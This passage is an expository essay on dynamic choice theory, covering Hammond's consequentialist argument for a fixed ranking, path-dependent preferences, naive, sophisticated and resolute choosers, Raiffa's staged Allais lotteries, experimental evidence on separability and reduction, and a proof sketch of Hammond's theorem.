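# Can preferences that depend on the past be dynamically consistent without one fixed ranking of outcomes?

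## Plans, later choices and preferences that look back

Dynamic choice theory is the part of decision theory that studies decisions an agent makes in stages, sometimes with news arriving between choices. Its central difficulty is that an agent can settle on the best available plan, learn nothing unexpected, and still later prefer to do something else. In papers of the 1970s and 1980s, the economist Peter Hammond argued that choice over time is coherent only if it follows one fixed and complete ranking, and that under risk this ranking must obey expected utility theory. The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen replied that an agent can carry out its plans without such a ranking if its preferences depend on how it reached the current choice, what might have happened instead, or what it had planned. Such preferences are called path-dependent.

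### Trees, plans and lotteries

A decision tree is a diagram of a sequence of choices and chance events. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, chance determines the branch at each chance node, and every path through the tree ends in an outcome. For example, a traveller chooses between the train and the car. If she picks the train, the railway may cancel it, and she then has to choose between the bus and a night at home. This tree has two choice nodes and one chance node. A plan specifies what to do at every choice node the agent might reach, so if the traveller's plan starts with taking the train, it must also specify whether she takes the bus or stays home if the train is cancelled.

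A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, such as £10 on heads and nothing on tails. Once an agent has fixed a plan, only chance determines the outcome, so each plan amounts to one lottery over final outcomes. Expected utility theory ranks lotteries by giving each outcome a number, called its utility, and adding up the utilities weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The agent prefers the lottery with the larger sum. If a week at the sea is worth 10, a week at home 6 and a week in hospital 0, an even chance of sea or hospital is worth 5, so the agent stays at home.

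The controversial part of the theory is the independence axiom. If an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, it must also prefer A mixed with any third lottery C to B mixed with C in the same proportion, and the other way round. In symbols, for any probability p above zero:

A ≻ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C

The independence axiom implies that someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails". She gets water on tails either way, so the gambles differ only in whether she gets tea or coffee on heads. An expected utility maximiser always satisfies the axiom, because the shared outcome adds the same amount to the expected utility of both gambles. Conversely, Hammond (1992) explains in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* that a complete, transitive ranking satisfying independence takes the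 expected utility form if it is also continuous, meaning that preferences don't jump suddenly as probabilities shift.

Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, call preferences complete if, for any two options, the agent either strictly prefers one or is indifferent between them. Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A static ordering is a complete and transitive ranking that the agent uses unchanged at every node.

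Completeness is a stronger condition than it may seem. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Kay, who ranks neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course above the other. Adding a seventh day at the beach does not change this. If Kay had been indifferent between the original options, the extra day would have made her prefer the holiday, so her ranking has a gap rather than a tie.

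### The potential addict

Hammond's best-known example, from 1976, involves no chance. In Lotito's version, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, someone is deciding whether to start on an addictive drug. At the first choice node, n0, she can abstain, which leads to outcome c, or try the drug. If she tries it, she reaches a second node, n1, where she can stop while the drug is still harmless (outcome a) or go on and live as an addict (outcome b). At n0 she ranks a above c and c above b. At n1 she ranks b above a, which is all that being addicted means in this example. She has no false beliefs, and nothing that happens surprises her.

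A naive chooser picks whichever plan looks best now and does not ask whether she will carry it out. She starts on the drug meaning to stop, finds at n1 that she would rather go on, and ends at b, the outcome she had ranked last. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she would go on at n1, so she rules out the plan of trying the drug and stopping. That leaves b and c, and she abstains, which gives her c. A resolute chooser picks the plan she judges best at the start and carries it out even if she would prefer something else when considering a later node afresh. She tries the drug, stops, and gets a.

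By the ranking at n0, the resolute chooser does best and the naive chooser worst. This scoring uses the earlier self's preferences; at n1 the naive chooser has exactly what she then wants. Nor does the scoring show that everyone should be resolute, because outcome a may not be available. In Lotito's version, the agent is certain that if he starts he will become an addict. If that is true whatever he resolves, a was never available, and a "resolute" chooser who aims for it is actually naive. If it is true only when he makes no resolve, a remains available. The sophisticated chooser tries to forecast her later choice, while the resolute chooser treats it as something she can settle now.

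An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each node she reaches, she still prefers to carry out the plan she judged best at the start. The naive chooser fails this test at n1. The sophisticated chooser passes in a modest sense, because she compares only the plans she expects to follow, adopts the best of them, and never reaches the node where her preferences reverse. The resolute chooser is harder to classify. Lotito describes her as choosing against her preferences at n1, in which case she follows her plan without preferring to. One could also hold that resolving to stop changes what she prefers at n1. Her conduct and preferences would then both match her plan, and her preference at n1 would be path-dependent.

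Separability is the condition that choice at a node depends only on what can still happen from there. Many economists call this consequentialism, but Hammond uses that word to mean that the consequences an agent chooses depend only on which consequences are feasible, not on the shape of the tree. We can test for separability by offering the part of the tree from n1 onward to the same addicted agent as a new problem. At n1, the naive and sophisticated choosers would go on with the drug in both the full tree and the new problem. The resolute chooser stops in the full tree but goes on in the new problem, where she has no earlier resolve to follow, so resolute choice violates separability.

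When one outcome is removed at a time, only the resolute chooser's choices between the remaining two fit a single ranking. If the drug comes as a single harmless dose, b is unavailable and the sophisticated chooser takes the dose, choosing a over c. If the first dose leads straight to addiction, a is unavailable and she abstains, choosing c over b. If she cannot avoid the first dose, c is unavailable and she goes on taking the drug, choosing b over a. These three choices form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. The naive chooser makes the same three choices. The resolute chooser also picks a over c and c over b, but when she cannot avoid the first dose, she resolves beforehand to stop, and so picks a over b. Her choices match the ranking she held at n0.

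Hammond's 1976 paper has a general result of this sort. According to its abstract, on the University of Warwick's page *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, naive and sophisticated choice correspond to a preference relation, under special assumptions, only where the two coincide. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, find conditions under which they coincide for a consumer of a single good, and under which an unchanging utility function can represent the common plan. The consumer's tastes change, but she behaves as if they did not. When chance is not involved, then, the evidence tends to support Hammond, since the chooser in the drug example whose choices are consistent is the one who sticks to a fixed ranking of outcomes, even though this means acting against her taste of the moment.

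### Strotz's consumer

The naive and sophisticated types predate Hammond's example. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights each future date by how far off it is. At date τ she maximises the sum over time of λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t], where C(t) is consumption at t, u is the utility it brings at t, and λ is the weight. The weight on a given date therefore changes as that date gets closer.

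Suppose the weights are 1 for this year, 1/2 for next year and 1/3 for the year after, and utility is logarithmic, so she divides her stock in proportion to the weights. In 1956 she has 66 units and plans to consume 36, then 18, then 12. In 1957 she has 30 units left, as planned, but 1957 now has weight 1 and 1958 has weight 1/2, so she consumes 20 instead of 18 and leaves 10. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 she would keep to her plan, because each year would always count twice as much as the next. Strotz proved that in his model the consumer confirms her earlier plans at every date exactly when she discounts at a constant rate, so that λ(t) = kᵗ.

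A consumer who does not notice the problem keeps revising her plans, and Strotz called her a spendthrift. One who does notice can choose the best of the plans she will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning and Hammond later named sophisticated choice. Alternatively, she can precommit by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest. Precommitment differs from resolute choice because it changes the tree. A would-be addict who arranges for a friend to lock the drug away after one dose no longer has a branch to b, whereas a resolute chooser still has the branch and declines it.

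### Fixed tastes that do not divide

The addict and the spendthrift abandon their plans because their tastes change, but an agent with constant tastes can also abandon hers. Suppose she ranks lottery A above lottery B, but ranks "B on heads, C on tails" above "A on heads, C on tails", which violates independence. Before the toss she plans to take B if the coin lands heads. When it does, C is no longer possible, so she chooses between A and B and takes A. Her ranking of lotteries has not changed, but it cannot be split into separate rankings for heads and tails, because the value to her of what she gets on heads depends on what she would have had on tails.

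The same problem arises when nobody knows the probabilities. In *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2010) considers agents who are dynamically inconsistent because their preferences violate the sure-thing principle, a condition related to independence that applies to bets on uncertain events. He treats Strotz's consistent planning as one way for them to deal with this inconsistency.

The coin example needs two assumptions besides the odd ranking. Before the toss, the agent judges a plan only by the lottery it amounts to, a principle that *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* lists as "reduction of sequential choice". After the toss, she compares A and B as though the tails branch had never existed, which is separability. Hammond's theorem on behaviour in decision trees relies on conditions of this kind. If she gives up separability and lets the lost chance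 of C keep counting after the coin has landed, she can still prefer B on heads and carry out her plan. But her preference between two lotteries then depends on something that is over and can no longer affect her.

### What a preference may depend on

Facts about the past can enter a preference in several ways, and they differ in how much the agent has to remember.

A preference may depend on what happened earlier. For example, someone who has eaten fish all week wants meat on Saturday. Strotz saw that this dependence is compatible with consistency. He let utility at each date depend on past consumption in any way, however complicated, and his condition for consistent planning stayed the same, provided that the utility function does not depend on the date at which the consumer evaluates her plan. Such a consumer ranks whole paths of consumption and applies the same ranking every year.

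A preference may depend on what could have happened but did not. A gambler who has won £50 may want to play again if the other possible prize was £1 million, but go home content if it was nothing. What happened to her and what she owns are the same in both cases. To reconstruct her preference, we would need to know the risks she ran as well as what happened.

Depending on an earlier plan is different from depending on the route taken or the prospects ahead. Two people have tried the drug and are now at n1. One had resolved beforehand to stop there, while the other tried it on a whim. They took the same route and face the same prospects, but the first may stop and the second may go on.

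Finally, a preference may depend on what the agent now holds. Someone who owns one painting refuses to swap it for another that she cannot rank against it, and she would have refused the reverse swap if she had owned the other. The past matters only because it determined which painting she owns now. She doesn't need to remember it, and separability can still hold, because keeping her current painting is still one of her options.

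In each case one can describe the agent by an augmented state, which combines its present situation with a record of the past facts its preferences depend on. Hammond's framework allows this because the consequence at the end of a path in his trees includes everything relevant that happened along it. Hammond remarks that if an earlier resolution matters, the history should include the resolution and whether the agent honoured it. For the addict, this gives four outcomes in place of a and b. The resolute chooser ranks "resolved to stop and stopped" above "resolved to stop and went on", and ranks "went on, having resolved nothing" above "stopped, having resolved nothing". These rankings compare different pairs of outcomes, so neither reverses the other.

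Hammond grants that if we can keep widening what counts as a consequence, the doctrine that choice follows consequences becomes a tautology, and that it has content only if we fix a definite list of what counts. An argument that every consistent agent "really" has a fixed ranking is therefore of little use until we know what is being ranked.

Must a dynamically consistent agent have a complete ranking, and if so, of outcomes, of lotteries, or of whole histories? In another abstract on the University of Warwick page, from 1977, Hammond comes close to an unqualified yes to the first part. He states that an individual's choices of a single lasting policy can always be extended to consistent choices over time, whatever the structure of the problem, if and only if they correspond to an ordering. This leaves open how finely to describe the things being ordered. One agent might have a complete ranking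 of lotteries that violates independence, and keep to its plans by remembering the branches it did not get. Another might have a stable ranking only of histories. Even a ranking of histories may have gaps that don't affect consistency at a given node. At n1 the addict chooses between histories that share a past, so her choice there doesn't show how she compares stopping after a resolve with stopping without one, or whether she compares them at all.

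## The Allais lotteries played in two stages

The ranking in the coin example violated independence. The best-known ranking of this kind comes from two choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa later redrew them as decision trees to argue that anyone who makes the usual pair of choices will plan one thing and do another.

### The two choices

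The first choice is between $1 million for sure and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. According to Lotito, the most common pattern in experiments is to take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

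To see why this violates independence, let A be $1 million for sure, and let B be a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. An 11% chance of B is a 10% chance of $5 million plus a 1% chance of nothing, so both of Allais's choices are between an 11% chance of A and an 11% chance of B. They differ only in the other 89%, which pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option the agent takes. Independence therefore requires an agent who prefers one of A and B to take the option containing it both times. For example, if the utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, an expected utility maximiser takes the option with B both times, because its expected utility is higher by 0.09 in each choice.

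A different rule produces Allais's pattern from the same utilities. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* sets out a version that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends as a theory of rational choice, called risk-weighted expected utility. It is a rank-dependent rule, meaning that the agent first ranks a lottery's outcomes from worst to best. She starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each step up to the next better one, weighting each gain by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's running example is r(p) = p², which gives less weight to good but unlikely outcomes. For the Allais lotteries:

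value = u($0) + P(at least $1m)² × [u($1m) − u($0)] + P($5m)² × [u($5m) − u($1m)]

With utilities 0, 1 and 2, both gains equal 1, so a lottery's value is the squared probability of winning at least $1 million plus the squared probability of winning $5 million. The sure million is worth 1, and the alternative is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. An 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and a 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02. The agent takes the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second, as most people in the experiments did.

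In both choices, the chance of $5 million adds 0.01 to the riskier option's value, but that option also lowers the chance of getting at least $1 million by one percentage point. The preference reverses because the squaring rule weights this drop differently in each choice. A fall from 100% to 99% reduces the value by 0.0199, while a fall from 11% to 10% reduces it by only 0.0021.

### Raiffa's urn

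In Raiffa's 1968 version, which Lotito retells, an urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and the agent draws one ball at 9.00. If it is orange, she gets a fixed prize. If it is white, she chooses between A and B at 9.05. The size of the orange prize determines which of Allais's choices she faces. If it is $1 million (the rich tree), planning to take A gives her a sure million, and planning to take B gives her the lottery with the 1% chance of nothing. If it is nothing (the poor tree), planning to take A gives her an 11% chance of $1 million, and planning to take B gives her a 10% chance of $5 million.

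| | Taking A | Taking B | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich tree, before the draw | 1 | 0.9901 | A |
| Poor tree, before the draw | 0.0121 | 0.02 | B |
| Either tree, after a white ball | 1 | 1.653 | B |

After a white ball is drawn, the agent can no longer win the orange prize. If she treats what remains as a new problem, A is worth 1 and B is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.653, so she prefers the gamble, B. This contradicts her plan in the rich tree, where she intended to take the safe option, A, but matches her plan in the poor tree.

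Another agent with Allais's pattern might prefer A after a white ball. She would keep to her plan in the rich tree but break it in the poor tree, where she had planned to take B. If she ranks A and B the same way at both nodes, she breaks her plan in one of the trees.

Raiffa's argument depends on the answers to two questions. If the agent draws a white ball, does her choice between A and B depend on what an orange ball would have paid? If she had to announce her choice at 8.55, would it differ from the choice she would make at 9.05? Answering no to both seems sensible, but then her announcement must be the same in both trees, which rules out Allais's pattern. Someone who wants to keep the pattern must answer yes to the first question and give up separability, answer yes to the second and give up dynamic consistency, or deny that an announcement at 8.55 is equivalent to choosing one of Allais's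 original lotteries.

### What each chooser gets in the rich tree

The naive chooser enters the rich tree intending to take A, but if she draws a white ball, she takes B. She has actually held the lottery worth 0.9901 since 8.55, although she thought she held a sure million.

She is also easy to exploit. Suppose the organiser has entered her for B and charges a small fee to change the entry. At 8.55 she pays to switch to A, because 1 is more than 0.9901. If a white ball is drawn, she pays again to switch back to B, because 1.653 is more than 1. She has then paid two fees to return to the option she started with.

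The sophisticated chooser predicts that she would take B after a white ball, so her only realistic plan is B, and she too gets the lottery worth 0.9901. Her foresight doesn't improve the result, because she has no choice before the draw that would let her avoid the node. She would therefore give up as much as 0.0099 of utility to commit to A in advance, which is $9,900 if her utility is linear between $0 and $1 million. Whether such a payment counts as exploitation is disputed. The naive chooser would pay nothing to commit, since she already expects to take A.

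The same $9,900 can be seen as the price of avoiding free information. Someone who makes a binding choice at 8.55 does not know the colour of the ball, while someone who chooses at 9.05 does. Knowing the colour would never hurt an expected utility maximiser here, but the sophisticated chooser would pay to choose without knowing it. Lotito reports that Machina counts this aversion to free information among the drawbacks of sophisticated choice.

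The resolute chooser plans A and takes A, so she gets the sure million, worth 1, without paying to be bound. The drawback is that at 9.05 she turns down an option she would value at 1.653 in a new problem and takes one she would value at 1. In the poor tree she takes B at a node with the same options. She can justify the difference only by appealing to something in the past, such as the risk she has already borne, as Machina proposes.

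### A game between successive selves

The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra formalised sophisticated choice under risk in a theory they called behavioural consistency. As Lotito describes it, they treat the decision maker as a collection of agents, one for each choice node. Each agent chooses the move at its node according to the preferences the person has there. The person's behaviour is then a subgame perfect equilibrium of the game between these agents, which means that each agent's move is the best one given what later agents will do, even at nodes the game never reaches.

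The theory makes more of a difference if the agent can refuse to play. Suppose that before the draw in the rich tree, someone offers her $995,000 to walk away, which has a utility of 0.995. There are now two players, her self at the start and her self at the later node. The first self ranks "play and take A" first (1), walking away second (0.995), and "play and take B" last (0.9901). The later self prefers B to A. Working backwards, the first self sees that the later self would take B, so she compares 0.995 for walking away with 0.9901 for playing, and walks away. The naive chooser turns down the money and ends up with B, the option she ranked last at the start.

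Karni and Safra call the plan to play and then take A "self-deceiving", because the agent knows what she will want later. But the behaviour their theory recommends is consistent only in the weak sense that the abstaining addict's was. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, calls behavioural consistency a weaker condition than dynamic consistency. Dividing the person into several selves also raises the question of whose preferences should count. Lotito cites an example by the economist Valentino Dardanoni in which naive choice leads to an outcome better for some of the selves and worse for none.

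The sophisticated chooser takes B in both the rich and poor trees, as an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would. But she accepts the offer of $995,000, while he refuses it because he values playing and taking B at 1.09. Her choices in the two trees seem to reveal a hidden ranking that satisfies expected utility, but her response to the offer does not fit that ranking.

All these choosers follow the principle of reduction, which means they judge a plan by the one-stage lottery it amounts to. An agent who gives up this principle can keep both separability and dynamic consistency. Etchart-Vincent credits the economist Uzi Segal with developing this approach. Suppose the agent values a tree stage by stage, working back from the end. She values the choice after a white ball at 1.653. The draw is then a lottery with an 89% chance of utility 1 and an 11% chance of utility 1.653,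 which is worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.653, or about 1.008, under the squaring rule. This is more than 1, so she plans to take B in the rich tree, and she still prefers B after a white ball. But if she is offered the same final probabilities in a single draw, she values the risky option at 0.9901 and takes the sure million. She never breaks a plan, but she cares how many stages a risk takes to resolve, even when nothing happens between them.

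### What people do when the choice comes in stages

An experimenter cannot see people's plans, and so cannot directly observe people breaking them. Etchart-Vincent therefore compares the staged problem with a version in which the same chance events occur in the same order but people must commit to a choice at the start. If they choose differently in the two versions, they are dynamically inconsistent. Offering the end of the tree as a new problem tests separability, as it did with the addict. Comparing the committed version with a single lottery that has the same final probabilities tests reduction.

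Most experiments of this kind have used the common ratio effect, a relative of Allais's pattern. Someone may prefer £8 for sure to an 80% chance of £14, yet prefer a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Played in stages, the second pair becomes a tree like the poor tree, where the agent first faces a 75% chance of leaving with nothing and otherwise chooses between £8 for sure and the 80% chance of £14.

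Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, broke down the possible explanations of this effect into four principles of dynamic choice and tested them with real money. They found that people violated timing independence, the principle that people choose the same option whether they commit to it before the chance event or choose after it.

Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, instead measured what people would pay to face such problems. Forty students at the University of York bid to play three decision problems in auctions where the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. Each problem came in a staged version, a version that required students to commit to a choice before the draw, and a single-stage version. In one problem, players had a 30% chance of reaching a choice between £4 for sure and an 80% chance of £12.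 The average bid was £4.51 for the staged version, £3.92 for the single-stage version and £2.42 for the committed version. The students also bid least for the committed version of the other two problems. The staged and single-stage bids did not differ significantly in any of the three.

None of the three choosers would bid like this. The naive and resolute choosers expect to carry out their plans, so they should value the staged and committed versions equally. The sophisticated chooser might pay more for the committed version but would never pay less. Hey and Paradiso suggest that people may dislike deciding early because they do not know what they will want later, or because they prefer to put decisions off. No plan in the £12 problem could win more than £2.88 on average, so the students overbid heavily for the staged version, and the amounts should be read with some caution. The bids also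 do not directly confirm the 1998 result about choices, because someone can dislike having to commit but still make the same choice in both versions.

Separability has held up better in the common ratio experiments. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) gave 377 people at the University of Nottingham one real decision each. One group chose between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. The others first had to survive a 75% risk of leaving with nothing. Some of them made a single pick from eight squares, six of which lost. The rest had to pick six of eight squares, one at a time, without hitting the single losing square. Of the people who faced no earlier risk, 56% took the gamble, compared with 48% of those who survived the single pick and 52% of those who survived all six. Chance alone could easily produce differences of this size.

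The experimenters collected so little data from each person to avoid assuming separability, the principle they wanted to test. If people make several choices and are paid for one at random, the whole experiment becomes a larger decision tree, and treating each choice as if it were the only one assumes separability.

These people's answers to a questionnaire suggest that they did not have ordinary expected utility preferences, which could have explained why separability held. In a hypothetical choice between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £12, 53% took the gamble. When the choice was between a 5% chance of £8 and a 4% chance of £12, 88% took the riskier option. After the squares, half of the 96 survivors gambled. If people counted the risk they had already survived, as Machina proposes, this share should have been much higher than in the group that faced no earlier risk. Only 4 of the 144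 people who made a real choice mentioned the past when they explained it.

Together, the 1998 and 2010 experiments suggest that people who show the common ratio effect tend to behave more like the naive or sophisticated chooser than the resolute one. At the node they look ahead, and their choice there may differ from the one they would have committed to.

But an agent can have the Allais pattern without the common ratio effect. The squaring rule never produces the common ratio effect. When two lotteries each have only one prize above zero, dividing both winning probabilities by four divides both values by sixteen, so their order stays the same. This is why the agent with the squaring rule keeps to her plan in the poor tree. She departs from it only in the rich tree, where the branch she missed would have paid her a million. In the Nottingham experiment, the missed branch always paid nothing,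 so the experiment could not show whether people respond to the size of a prize they have just missed.

In *Individual Dynamic Choice Behaviour and the Common Consequence Effect*, Ruiz Martos (2017) did vary that prize, using staged versions of Allais-type choices. Her results suggest that people obeyed reduction but violated dynamic consistency and separability, and that these failures were related to what the missed branch would have paid. This is the closest test of Raiffa's urn, and it makes the "bygones" result look less general. Perhaps people ignore a missed branch that would have paid nothing and find it harder to ignore one that would have paid a prize. Violating separability does not by itself make someone a resolute chooser, who would also have carried out her plan. In a follow-up, *Sequential Common Consequence Effect and Incentives*, Ruiz Martos (2018) compared real with hypothetical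 payments in similar problems and found no systematic shift in choices.

The evidence on reduction is mixed. *Reconsidering the common ratio effect* found that people obeyed reduction but violated coalescing, the principle that splitting one outcome into several branches makes no difference. For example, a 1% chance of nothing plus an 89% chance of nothing should count the same as a 90% chance of nothing. If people treat them differently, redrawing Allais's lotteries as trees could change their choices even if timing has no effect. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, however, found violations of reduction when it compared two-stage lotteries with equivalent single-stage ones. The results may differ partly because of the probabilities each experiment used. *When Allais meets Ulysses* gave the same people several multistage lotteries and found that the level of the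 probabilities played an important role in violations of reduction.

Allais's pattern may be less typical than its fame suggests. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2024) tested both effects with linked lotteries and found a small common ratio effect and a systematic tendency opposite to Allais's pattern. That tendency still violates independence, so the difficulty with staged choices remains, though it may appear in a different decision tree. *Ever since Allais* tested independence alongside two more basic conditions, that people have an ordering of lotteries and that they prefer more money to less. For most subjects, violations of independence were real but minor compared with violations of one or both of the other conditions. When the ordering condition fails, people have no fixed ranking of lotteries, so if they abandon a plan, that is weak evidence that a violation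 of independence was the cause.

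## Hammond's theorem on behaviour in decision trees

Expected utility theory requires a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. Allais's pattern violates only independence. Hammond's 1988 theorem derives both the ranking and independence from premises about how an agent behaves in decision trees, without assuming that the agent ranks anything.

Hammond recalled in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin 2019) that his supervisor, James Mirrlees, had introduced him to the money pump, a sequence of trades in which an agent with cyclical preferences pays for something it could have kept for free. Hammond noticed that the argument usually leaves out how the agent's shrinking wealth affects what it will pay for the next trade, so he looked for a better argument for transitivity. He found one in 1974–5, for trees without chance nodes, which became the first half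 of his theorem. In 1980 he realised that the same idea would yield the second half, independence, if he added chance nodes.

### The premises

The theorem is about a rule that permits one or more moves at each choice node of a decision tree. A tree's feasible set contains every consequence that some plan could lead to, or every lottery over consequences if the tree has chance nodes. Its chosen set contains those that the agent could reach by making only permitted moves.

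Hammond's 1992 paper states three premises about this rule.

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule covers every finite decision tree that one could build from a given stock of consequences.
- **Separability.** The rule permits the same moves at a node whether the node lies inside a larger tree or starts a tree of its own.
- **Hammond's consequentialism.** If two trees have the same feasible set, they have the same chosen set. A diner who picks from three dishes on one menu must end up with the same dish if the waiter first asks "fish or meat?" and then offers her two kinds of meat.

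Hammond calls the separability premise "consistency", but it concerns what the agent does, not whether she keeps to a plan. Even the naive chooser satisfies it, although she breaks her plan in Raiffa's rich tree. Hammond considers the premise almost a tautology, because an agent who has reached a node faces only the rest of the tree, and whatever she does there is her behaviour at that node. He told Mongin that the theorem depends far more on the consequentialist premise than on any other.

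### A ranking from trees with three options

Suppose an agent chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. We can offer her the three drinks in two stages, where she first either takes one drink or goes on to choose between the other two.

If tea is available at the first move, she would take coffee at the later node, so she never ends up with cocoa. If coffee is available first, she would take cocoa later, so she never ends up with tea. If cocoa is available first, she would take tea later, so she never ends up with coffee. All three trees have the same feasible set, so by consequentialism they must have the same chosen set. But each drink is missing from one of the chosen sets, so the shared set would have to be empty, and the rule always permits at least one option. An agent who satisfies the premises therefore cannot have this cycle.

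The full proof also has to cover ties. Let choice(F) be the set of options chosen from a feasible set F, and let x, y and z be any three options.

1. *Define the ranking.* Say that x is at least as good as y, or x ≽ y, if the agent permits x when x and y are the only options. She must permit at least one of them, so x ≽ y or y ≽ x. If she permits both, say that she is indifferent.

2. *A chosen option is at least as good as each of its rivals.* Suppose x is in choice({x, y, z}). Build a tree whose first move is between z and a later choice between x and y. By consequentialism, x is in this tree's chosen set. She can only reach x through the later node, so she must permit x there. By separability, she also permits x when x and y are the only options from the start, so x ≽ y.

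3. *Anything at least as good as a chosen option is also chosen.* Suppose x is in choice({x, y, z}) and y ≽ x. In the same tree, she may move to the later node, since that is the only way to reach x. By separability, she permits y there. She can therefore reach y by permitted moves, so y is also in choice({x, y, z}).

4. *The ranking is transitive.* Suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z. The agent must choose something from {x, y, z}. If she permits z, step 3 implies that she also permits y. If she permits y, step 3 implies that she also permits x. So she permits x in every case, and by step 2, x ≽ z.

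The same steps work with more than three options if all the options except x and y are available at the first move. From any finite set, the agent therefore permits exactly the options that are at least as good as every other member, and her behaviour maximises a complete and transitive ranking.

### How completeness gets in

Step 1 makes the ranking complete without using separability or consequentialism. It needs only a rule that permits at least one option in every two-option tree and a definition that treats two options as tied when both are permitted. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, defends the rule with the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that "Abstention from a decision cannot exist." If an agent can abstain, abstaining is one of her options. This is a good reason to think that she must do something, but it doesn't show that she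 has compared the options or that permitting both means valuing them equally.

The other premises then make it impossible to distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. Kay, who does not rank a beach holiday against a painting course, permits either the course or the six-day holiday when these are her only options. She also permits either the course or the seven-day holiday. On Hammond's definition, the course is therefore tied with both holidays. Transitivity would then make the holidays tied with each other, but they are not, because she never takes six days when she could have seven.

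Kay's choices in two trees break the premises. In the first tree, she chooses between the course and a later choice between the six-day and seven-day holidays. She would take the seven-day holiday at the later node, so she ends up with either that or the course. In the second, she chooses between the seven-day holiday and a later choice between the six-day holiday and the course. If she may still end up with the course, she must be permitted to move to the later node. But under separability, she may then take the six-day holiday at that node, although she turned down a better one to get there. The trees have the same feasible set but different chosen sets.

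Kay could satisfy the premises by filling the gap, for example by always choosing the course. She could also refuse the six-day holiday at the later node *because* she has turned down seven days, but that violates separability. The theorem therefore excludes incomplete preferences only when the agent's permitted moves must match exactly across trees. Even if an agent passes this test, the theorem shows only that her behaviour fits a complete ranking. She need not have consulted one, since she might have filled the gap by an arbitrary habit.

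### A chance node before the choice

To derive independence, we put a chance node before a choice between two lotteries, A and B. The agent reaches the choice with probability p and otherwise gets a third lottery, C. Her two plans lead to pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C.

By separability, she permits A at the choice node exactly when she would permit A in a new problem, which is when A ≽ B. As long as p is above zero, the mixture containing A is in the tree's chosen set exactly when she permits A at the choice node. By consequentialism, she must treat the two mixtures in the same way if she chooses between them directly, with no stages. Therefore:

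A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C

This is the independence axiom. In Raiffa's rich tree, p is 0.11, A and C are both a sure $1 million, and B is the gamble. With the squaring rule, the naive and sophisticated choosers take B in this tree but choose the sure million in a single draw, so they violate consequentialism. The resolute chooser takes the sure million both times and violates separability instead.

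The proof fails if p is zero. Both plans would then lead to C. If every plan with an acceptable result is itself acceptable, the agent could therefore permit either A or B at a node she will never reach. Separability would extend this to every new choice, making her indifferent between all lotteries. Hammond avoids this by removing zero-probability branches from the tree.

If the chance node's branches depend on events without known probabilities, a similar tree yields the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, when two plans have the same result unless a certain event occurs, the agent must choose between them by comparing what they lead to if it does.

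### Accepting the ranking without independence

The proof of transitivity uses separability only at nodes the agent reaches by her own moves, while the proof of independence uses it at a node she reaches by chance. Machina and McClennen assume an ordering but deny that a subtree is equivalent to a new problem, which lets them reject independence. Hammond objected to Mongin that if Machina and McClennen distinguish subtrees from new problems after chance events, they have no reason to treat the two as equivalent in trees without risk. They would then lose Hammond's argument for having an ordering.

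This objection has a principled answer. When the agent makes a move of her own, the lottery she is heading for does not change, so if it was the best available at the start, it is still the best of what remains. But a chance event removes part of the lottery, and a ranking that violates independence may then favour a different option, as the squaring rule does after a white ball. An agent can therefore apply separability after her own moves, give it up after chance events, and keep a complete ranking of lotteries that violates independence.

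Hammond's other worry, which is harder to answer, is that if the past can matter, an agent facing any decision tree has to consider what came before it, including her own resolutions. Every tree that people draw is a subtree of a larger one covering someone's whole life. An agent who rejects separability therefore needs to say where her tree starts, or she can't use her theory to decide what to do in the tree she faces.

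### What continuity adds

The three premises do not quite imply expected utility. Any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence also satisfies the premises, and some of these rankings cannot be represented by a utility function. Hammond gives an example with three consequences, which we can take to be £1,000, nothing and death. The agent prefers whichever lottery has the lower probability of death. She considers the chance of £1,000 only if both lotteries have the same probability of death, and then she prefers the one with the higher chance.

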